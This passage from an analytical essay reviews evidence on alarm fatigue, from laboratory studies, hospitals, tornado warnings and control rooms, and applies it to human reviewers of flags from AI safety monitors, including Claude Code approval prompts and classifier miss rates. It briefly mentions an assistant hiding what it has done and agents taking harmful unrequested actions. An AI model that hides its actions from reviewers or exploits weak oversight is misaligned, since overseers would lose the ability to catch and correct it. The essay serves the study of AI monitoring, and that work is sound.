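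However, only about half of the people with such alarms followed the best strategy. The matchers lost points by responding to alarms they had good reason to think false. When checking became possible, participants were more reluctant to risk a miss than a needless response, although either error lost them two points. At 90% precision, most accepted a one-in-ten chance of acting needlessly, but at 10% precision, they would not accept a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a faulty container. People appear to give missed dangers extra weight, which an operator would want.

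The argument that people miss true alarms because their attention fails relies mostly on visual search experiments. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They had no competing task and were trying to find the tools, so it is hard to argue that they chose to ignore them. But Wolfe's group later attributed most of the effect to people requiring more evidence to report a target after many pictures without one. People who have learned that targets are rare are right to do this, by the same Bayesian reasoning used to set a detector's threshold, unless a miss is much worse than a false report.

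The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If reviewers have sensibly concluded that the alarms are not worth their time, telling them to be vigilant will do little, and the operator has to raise precision, make checks quicker or reward reviewers for the dangers they find. If reviewers' attention is failing, shorter sessions and breaks might help even if precision stays the same. Raising precision should help in either case.

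Reviewers' incentives also differ from the operator's. When a missed problem would be harmful enough, the operator benefits from having every alarm read carefully. But a reviewer whose manager counts closed cases benefits from closing them quickly, so careless reading can be sensible for the reviewer even when it seriously harms the operator.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that when people cannot check alarms and misses are very harmful, an operator should require them to respond to every alarm, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance systems. Pilots can follow this rule because they get few such alarms, but with 999,000 alarms a day it would be impossible unless the response were automatic.

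### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers there responded more slowly. They concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes. A companion analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five facilities and also found that higher false alert rates were not associated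 with slower or missing responses to real alerts.

The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the radar themselves, so they could quickly check an alert against what they saw. This matches the laboratory finding that people who can verify an alarm rarely ignore it. More than half of the alerts were also real, and at that level students respond to most alarms even without checking. The study therefore shows that skilled people who can see the situation for themselves tolerate a moderate number of false alarms. It provides little evidence about detectors whose alerts are real only one time in a hundred, or about reviewers who would never have opened the conversation without the flag.

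A sample of five facilities could also miss a small effect. Wickens and colleagues note that investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions, but collisions are too rare to appear in a sample this size.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength, tornado frequency and warning time.

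The effect was large, but the method is indirect, because casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event, about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

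Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that frequent false alarms made people less likely to respond. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and matched each person to five years of warning records for their county. The county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter or other precautions. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

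This null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The false alarm ratio averaged about 87% across participants, and about 30% of them lived in counties where no warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. The surveys mostly compared high ratios with slightly higher ones, so they could not show what would happen if the ratio fell to, say, 40%. Trainor and colleagues also questioned people sooner after the event.

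It is unclear what explains the positive results if people do not know their county's false alarm ratio, as both surveys indicate. People may learn to distrust warnings from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, or areas with high ratios may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023), high false alarm ratios make warnings less effective over time. But Trainor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on hurricanes and floods had shown no such effect.

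Forecasters have meanwhile acted as though false alarms do make people respond less. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now set a higher threshold for warnings, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time for residents. Simmons told the paper that this trade had merit. The higher threshold helps only if the better response to warnings outweighs the harm from missing more tornadoes.

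Even if accepting many false alarms is right for tornadoes, residents probably find it easier than reviewers of AI systems to keep taking warnings seriously. Residents receive only a few warnings a year, they may die if they ignore a real one, and they can check the sky for signs of a tornado.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Coding agents offer a closer comparison. Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software, traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. The type of action triggers these prompts, whether or not anything looks suspicious, but like a detector's false alarms, they leave the user with a long series of requests to inspect, very few of which matter.

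Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%. The company infers that many users click through by reflex, and notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

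Neither figure shows whether users are careless. If 97% of commands are safe and useful, a careful user should approve 97% of them. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not show that they inspect plans for danger.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it tested people on a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

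The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from alarm fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the timing of the swap. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

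The company was announcing a change that replaced most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the result. In an earlier, more cautious post, it wrote that the switch is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and that its classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

Records of real use support the experiment's result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the sessions and users who choose different modes may do different work.

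Many users had turned the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Laboratory studies miss this response because students running a simulated plant cannot disconnect the alarm.

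### From the control panel to the review queue

A reviewer who reads flagged conversations later has some advantages over the people in these experiments. The reviewer has no five-second limit, can check the conversation itself, and isn't being interrupted, since reviewing is the job. Based on the evidence from Manzey and colleagues, these advantages should make ignored alarms less common.

But a reviewer cannot easily ignore an alarm in a queue the way a student ignores a red light, because somebody has to close the case. The reviewer is more likely to look quickly and reach the wrong verdict, which is closer to what Wolfe's searchers and Anthropic's testers did. Alarms can also be hard to check. A faulty container showed up clearly in the data, but a conversation in which an assistant hides what it has done may look normal on a quick read.

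The biggest difference between the experiments and the invented detector is precision. The lowest level Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, where about four of every 42 alarms were real, and participants saw one every few minutes. The invented detector's precision is about 11,000 times lower. If probability matching held at that level, which no experiment has tested, staff would act on about nine of the day's 999,000 alarms and on a real one about once in 34 years.

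Reviewers also lack the feedback that the students in Germany had. The students practised with a buzzer that sounded after each wrong decision, and the researchers told them the alarm's true error rates. A reviewer who wrongly closes a case will usually not find out, and real dangers are too rare for reviewers to learn from them. To measure how many dangerous conversations its reviewers catch, an operator would have to plant some in the queue, much as Anthropic's vendor planted a dangerous command.

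## What has happened to alarms in hospitals?

Nurses work among needless alarms for years, while volunteers in laboratory studies hear them for an hour or two. A patient can die if a nurse misses a real alarm. A bedside monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a measurement leaves a set range or its software detects a dangerous rhythm. Because monitors detect specified problems, they are closer to guard models than to novelty detectors. But their limits are usually set for a typical patient rather than the one in the bed, and much of what they flag is unusual but harmless.

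### 2.5 million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million were for heart rhythm, 613,000 for measurements outside their limits and 792,000 for technical faults such as a loose electrode. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 sounded. That was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

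Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms against the other signals from the same moment. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the blood pressure trace kept pulsing. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

Some of these alarms were mistakes, since a patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to trigger one. Others came from patients whose heartbeats look odd for a known and stable reason, such as a pacemaker. Patients with long-standing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, set off repeated alarms about a condition their nurses already knew about. Those alarms were correct but useless, like a novelty detector's alarms on Swahili. Drew and colleagues recommended sounding the atrial fibrillation alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

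The hospital's settings also added to the noise. The manufacturer had set the atrial fibrillation alarm to a silent message, and the hospital had changed it to a beep. The hospital had also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130.

### What counts as false

Published figures for the share of hospital alarms that are false range from about 15% to more than 99%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count only alarms in which the monitor was wrong about the patient, while others also count nuisance alarms. The difference is clearest in studies that made both counts on the same alarms.

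*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) distinguished correct alarms from alarms that needed action at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Drew and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. The monitors reported it 3,861 times. Only 168 of those alarms were correct, and in 93% of the 168 the rhythm did not last long enough to need treatment.

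| Alarms | Monitor was wrong | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, adult intensive care | 96% | 99.7% |
| All clinical alarms, children's intensive care | 24% | 87% |
| All clinical alarms, children's ward | 61% | 99% |

On the children's ward, 87% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were accurate, but none of them needed a response. Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because studies use them so differently.

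Many authors are less careful to separate false alarms from clinically insignificant ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that 85% to 99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant", while *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* describes almost the same range, 86% to 99.5%, as simply false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which 43.6% were false positives, then adds that 85% to 99% of alarms need no intervention. All three figures can be right, but only the last includes every alarm that sounded when there was no danger.

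Some of the variation is real. Seriously ill patients have more emergencies, and this higher base rate means that more of their alarms matter. In Philadelphia, about 13% of alarms in intensive care needed action, compared with 1% on the ward. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions to Reduce Alarm Frequency*, found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from under 1% to 36% across 24 observational studies. They summarize this as 74% to 99% of alarms needing no action, but their highest figure of 36% implies a lower end of 64%.

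Researchers can also misjudge which alarms needed action. If they call an alarm actionable only when somebody acted on it, they count every emergency that staff ignored as a false alarm. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by also counting alarms that should have led to action. In many of the studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, one person made these judgements and nobody checked them.

### How quickly nurses respond

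Laboratory studies suggest that people answer fewer alarms as the share of real ones falls, but until 2015 there was almost no evidence from hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long nurses took to enter or look into a room after a potentially life-threatening alarm sounded with no clinician there. They grouped these alarms by how many needless ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

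| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, slowest tenth | Ward, median response | Ward, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | over 18.6 | 9.8 minutes | over 25.0 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | over 22.5 | 11.6 minutes | over 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | over 32.0 | 8.3 minutes | over 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 needless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses got slower. The groups were small, with only 27 alarms in the noisiest intensive-care group, and the study had too few nurses to adjust for how busy each one was or how ill the patients were. The researchers also classed alarms as life-threatening by type alone, so nearly all the alarms that nurses answered slowly were needless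 too.

A larger study by Bonafide and others in 2017 suggests that nurses can often tell which alarms are serious. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one ward for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*). But nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, compared with seven minutes for all alarms (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*). The hospital concludes that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

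If so, slow responses to the rest look like a sensible use of time. But fifty alarms from one ward are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous delay. Nurses also know things about a patient that the monitor does not record, whereas someone reviewing a flagged chatbot conversation has only the text to go on.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured far more responses. Their records cover 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023, about 85% of them technical. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, in a median of 11 seconds, and low-severity alarms in 132 seconds. The median for high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and the median for low-severity alarms rose by one second for every 4.8.

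Technical alarms ranged from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that 250 more an hour would add two seconds to the typical response to a high-severity alarm and 52 seconds to the typical response to a low-severity one. This is good evidence that staff maintain their response to the most serious alarms when technical alarms increase.

Johansson and colleagues' result doesn't show that every serious alarm gets a quick answer, because they modelled the median response time. On the Philadelphia ward, the median stayed flat while the slowest responses more than doubled. Staff also confirm an alarm by pressing a button, which they can do without examining the patient. The researchers could not tell which alarms were real, so they could not measure whether staff responded more slowly to real ones. Their published counts also contain an error.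 The two severity groups add up to 3,291 more than the total number of clinical alarms, and there are more alarms for mild oxygen shortage, a low-severity type, than for the whole low-severity group. The labels on the two counts may have been switched.

### Surveys, interviews and workload

Nurses describe much worse behaviour than these recordings show. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure is little evidence of how often this happens, because a nurse who once silenced a faulty sensor could truthfully agree. Other questionnaires give milder results. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 219 intensive-care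 nurses in Iran, in which 57.5% scored as having no alarm fatigue and none as having the most severe level.

Researchers don't agree on what alarm fatigue is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. Sixteen of the measurements they list used questionnaires, and six used direct observation. Some questionnaires ask about headaches and irritability as well as missed alarms, so a nurse who answers every alarm can still get a high score for alarm fatigue.

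Studies that observed staff directly also had mixed results. Among the studies in Paine and colleagues' review, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit failed to respond to 6% of alarms within 45 seconds. On a children's ward elsewhere, 41% of even the most urgent alarms got no response within a minute.

Interviews can reveal disabled alarms, which the recordings above would miss because an alarm that never sounds has no response time. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a nurse says that colleagues sometimes turn off blood pressure monitoring, after which the machine stays silent even if the pressure drops to 20. This may be rare, but it could do more harm than a slow response.

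Workload makes these findings harder to interpret. Alarms are most frequent when a unit is full and its patients are very ill, which is also when nurses have the least time to answer. A nurse who arrives late may have stopped trusting the alarm or may be helping somebody else. In the 2017 study, nurses who had only one patient responded faster, and all nurses slowed down a little with each hour of the shift. An earlier study in Paine and colleagues' review found slower responses to patients with the most alarms (57.6 seconds, against 45.4 for those with the fewest), but no link between response time and the number of false alarms. These results fit overload better than distrust of the alarms.

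To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the number of needless alarms while keeping the workload the same, as laboratory experiments do. None of these hospital studies did this. This matters to an AI operator because hiring more reviewers would fix a shortage of time but might not help reviewers who no longer believe the alarms.

### An alert for sepsis

A bedside monitor mostly compares one measurement with one limit. Hospitals also use statistical models that combine many measurements into a risk score and alert staff when the score passes a threshold, which is much closer to how an AI detector works. The best-known example predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly with antibiotics. Like a guard model, it learned from labelled cases. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software,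 and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. At the threshold they tested, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
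| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of all patients but caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it flagged 17% of the patients who did not. Its AUROC was 63%, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

Doctors had already noticed sepsis in many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or about one alert in 38. Precision alone does not measure an alarm's value, which depends on what people would have missed without it.

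A precision of 12% is tolerable only because sepsis is common in hospitals. If a monitor for an AI system had the same recall and false positive rate, and one input in 10 million were dangerous, about one alarm in five million would be real.

Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Tuning does seem to matter, since Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the original model's AUROC ranged from 55% to 73% across nine hospitals in one network. But changing the alert threshold cannot improve how well the model ranks patients by risk. In a 2024 study from Michigan, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model did no better than chance when they used only the scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. It was apparently picking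 up signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests they ordered.

Sepsis alerts also became more frequent when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues also studied 24 US hospitals in the first weeks of COVID-19 and found that total sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by about 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. COVID-19 patients were often dangerously ill, so these alerts were not meaningless, but they did not indicate the bacterial infections that antibiotics treat. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

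Even so, a weak detector can help if someone is responsible for acting on its alerts. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed the alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some emergency patients and hid them for others. Among 598 patients, those whose staff saw the alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The first group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial covered a single emergency department, so it cannot show whether staff would keep responding for years.

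### Warnings about prescriptions

When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings.

Doctors are right to override useless warnings, so a high override rate alone doesn't prove alarm fatigue. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 warnings to doctors outside hospitals. The doctors overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The remaining overrides are more worrying, because the doctors dismissed warnings that deserved attention even with the patient's record in front of them.

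Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test whether clinicians have too much to process at once or gradually stop noticing a familiar alert. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder about recommended care with each additional reminder in the same visit. They were also less likely to accept one when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

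This study is the clearest attempt to separate the effect of alert volume from that of general workload, and it suggests that the problem is the alerts themselves. But the study did not assign clinicians different numbers of alerts. Patients with complicated illnesses set off more reminders and leave less time for each, which could also explain the result. If the result holds for reviewers of AI systems, removing repeat alarms about the same conversation would help more than asking reviewers to stay alert.

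### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 newspapers reported the death of a patient at a leading US medical centre. According to Drew and colleagues, the monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but no staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a safety alert about medical alarms in 2013. It counted 98 harmful events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths and 13 cases of permanent loss of function. Zhu, Wei and colleagues write that the real number may be up to ten times higher.

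These figures show that people die after staff miss or disable alarms, but they don't reliably show how often alarm fatigue is the cause. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and they are more likely to report a death than a near miss. The count also includes alarms that staff had set incorrectly or could not hear. Even when an alarm sounded, an investigator has to work out afterwards whether the nurse ignored it, missed it or was busy with another patient. There is also no matching count of patients saved by alarms, which a hospital would need before deciding how many alarms to switch off.

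### Attempts to reduce alarms

In 2014 Deborah Whalen and colleagues described a change at Boston Medical Center that many other hospitals have since cited. Monitors on a heart ward had beeped whenever a patient's heart rate crossed a limit and stopped when it returned, so nurses had learned they could ignore the beeps. The hospital widened the limits, silenced alarms that needed no response and moved the important ones to the highest level, which sounds until a nurse deals with it. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the team found no increase in harm to patients.

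Paine and colleagues reviewed this study and seven others. Six of the eight are summarised below, including both randomised trials.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wider limits and new alarm levels (Boston) | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in harmful events |
| Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% (randomised) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% instead of 2% |
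| Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier end to monitoring (children's ward) | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies |
| Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day; no earlier count | Rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Disposable wires (randomised) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No harm found |
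| Fresh electrodes every day | 46% fewer per bed | Not measured |

The oxygen trial shows the risk of a looser threshold most directly. Lowering the limit removed three in five alarms, but three times as many patients had a sustained shortage of oxygen, probably because nurses learned of falling levels later. Better wires and fresh electrodes avoid this trade-off because they improve the signal without changing what counts as dangerous.

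Hospitals can also delay the alarm. In a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have silenced most of them. But some short alarms may have ended because a nurse stepped in. The researchers in the oxygen trial calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but it would have delayed the response to sudden, severe drops.

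Training had a smaller effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61% of intensive-care nurses' responses as ineffective, meaning that the nurses delayed, ignored, silenced or switched off the alarm without finding its cause. After they received a manual on handling alarms, the share was still 53%.

The evidence that alarm reduction is safe is weaker than the evidence that it works. Most of the studies compared one unit before and after a change, often with several changes at once, and some did not measure effects on patients. Serious harm is also rare enough that a small study can miss it. By the rule of three, a ward that treats 1,000 patients after a change and sees no alarm-related death can only be confident that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. The oxygen trial could detect harm because it measured whether patients had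 a minute of low oxygen, which is more common than death.

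## What has happened to alarms in control rooms and security centres?

A nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient. Operators of a refinery or a railway have less to check an alarm against, because they see the equipment mostly through the control system that also raises the alarms. Writers on alarms often cite two accidents to show what can go wrong, but the official investigations support narrower conclusions than the usual accounts.

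### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its processing units. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from one unit and exploded, causing 26 minor injuries. An investigation published in 1997 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that operators had kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes that carry surplus gas to the flare, and one of those pipes broke.

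In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. According to *Alarm management*, on the specialist website Human Factors 101, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority although many were only informative, and the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

The case summary in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* puts less weight on alarms. It reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective, but it also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for safety, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

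The case is also weak evidence for alarm fatigue. The operators were overloaded in those 11 minutes because the plant really was in trouble and many measurements had gone wrong at once, so more accurate alarms would not have helped much. The closest equivalent for an AI service would be a faulty model update that sets off thousands of related alarms within a few minutes, most of them correct.

HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor and making the critical ones stand out. It added that the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

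### The Washington Metro, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people on the moving train, including its operator. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

Metro's track consists of about 3,000 sections called track circuits. The control system detects a train when its wheels divert a signal running through the rails of a section. Five days before the accident, a crew replaced a component on one circuit and raised its transmitter power. A stray signal then imitated the normal one, so the circuit registered as empty while almost every train passed over it. On 22 June a slow-moving train stopped entirely inside that section. The control system no longer detected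 it and sent the next train a speed command of 55 miles an hour.

The control centre's software raised an alarm when a circuit registered as empty but the circuits around it implied that a train was there. This happened about 3,000 times a week across the network. The opposite alarm, for a circuit that registered as occupied with no train on it, occurred about 5,000 times a week. Around 100 faulty circuits produced most of the alarms of each type. Metro had classed these alarms as minor because they were so common, so the software acknowledged and deleted any that a controller had not responded to within 60 seconds.

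Tyson (2010), reporting on the investigation for The Washington Post, wrote that track circuit problems set off thousands of alarms each week and that controllers were not acknowledging them. The NTSB inferred from the number of alarms that they "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. But it concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision, which killed nine people, or to warn either train. Their screens were not designed to give timely collision warnings, and it was unclear what Metro wanted them to do about these alarms.

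The official probable cause was the faulty circuit equipment and Metro's failure to adopt a better circuit test, which it had developed after two trains nearly collided in 2005. The probable cause does not mention alarms. The contributing factors include a poor safety culture and a failure to maintain and monitor the train control system. The investigators also found that managers gave malfunctions a low priority, which probably influenced how technicians and controllers responded to them.

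The alarms could have been most useful to maintenance staff in the five days before the accident. If somebody had counted alarms per circuit, they might have noticed that one circuit began failing just after a crew had worked on it. The network-wide total would have hidden the change.

Metro's software also deleted, without raising an alarm, any train whose track signals disappeared for 30 seconds. The rule was meant to clear the more than 1,000 "ghost trains" that flickering circuits created on controllers' screens each week, but it would also delete a real train that had stopped on a failed circuit.

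Shortly before the collision, the operator of the moving train announced during a pause that there was a train ahead, although she could not have seen one from there. The investigators thought she had probably come to trust the automatic system. In Meyer's terms, the controllers had probably lost compliance with the alarms, while she still relied on the system when it gave no sign of danger.

### Limits on alarms per operator

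After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned a survey of industrial control rooms from Bransby and Jenkinson, who found similar problems across industry. Their work became the main basis of EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999 and that reached its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). It sets two well-known limits for each operator:

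- fewer than one alarm per ten minutes on average in normal running
- no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset

The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 later adopted its approach. Both treat about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets of one to two alarms per ten minutes, with more than ten alarms in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, companies often copy such targets directly from the three documents.

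The limit for normal running seems to rest on experience and judgement rather than experiments. The limit for upsets has some experimental support, though it came after the guide. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) report that researchers filmed operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy at most 80% of the time, each alarm needs about 61 seconds, so one operator can handle roughly ten in ten minutes. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken the two operators nearly two hours.

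*Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) shows how a rough number can turn into a standard. The HSE survey included a questionnaire on which operators rate each alarm from "action" to "nuisance", and the survey report described the weights for converting these ratings into a score as "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 omitted that caveat and added a target score, which it described as a suggestion based on experience. The third edition kept the target but omitted that description.

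When Atkinson tested the questionnaire, trained operators disagreed about which alarms were useful. In one simulated emergency, 13 operators rated the same 28 alarms in the same order. Their agreement was about 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. For one alarm, five operators said they needed to act, while another called it a nuisance. This matters for AI monitoring because measuring precision from reviewers' verdicts assumes that two reviewers would usually agree.

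Plants often miss the limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 control consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one to two. No console met the limit for upsets throughout the study, and 24 had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The companies supplied more data from their better consoles, so the wider industry was probably doing worse, although the averages include some abnormal periods. The data are more than 20 years old, but a decade later the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) still said that meeting EEMUA 191 could mean cutting alarms roughly tenfold.

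For comparison, each reviewer in the hypothetical AI service with 999,000 alarms a day spends two minutes on an alarm.

| | Alarms per person in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 limit, normal running | fewer than 1 |
| Median console, Reising and Montgomery | 1.8 |
| Average in HSE's earlier survey, as they report it | about 5 |
| Reviewer in the invented AI service | 5 |
| EEMUA 191 limit after a major upset | 10 |
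| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | about 125 |

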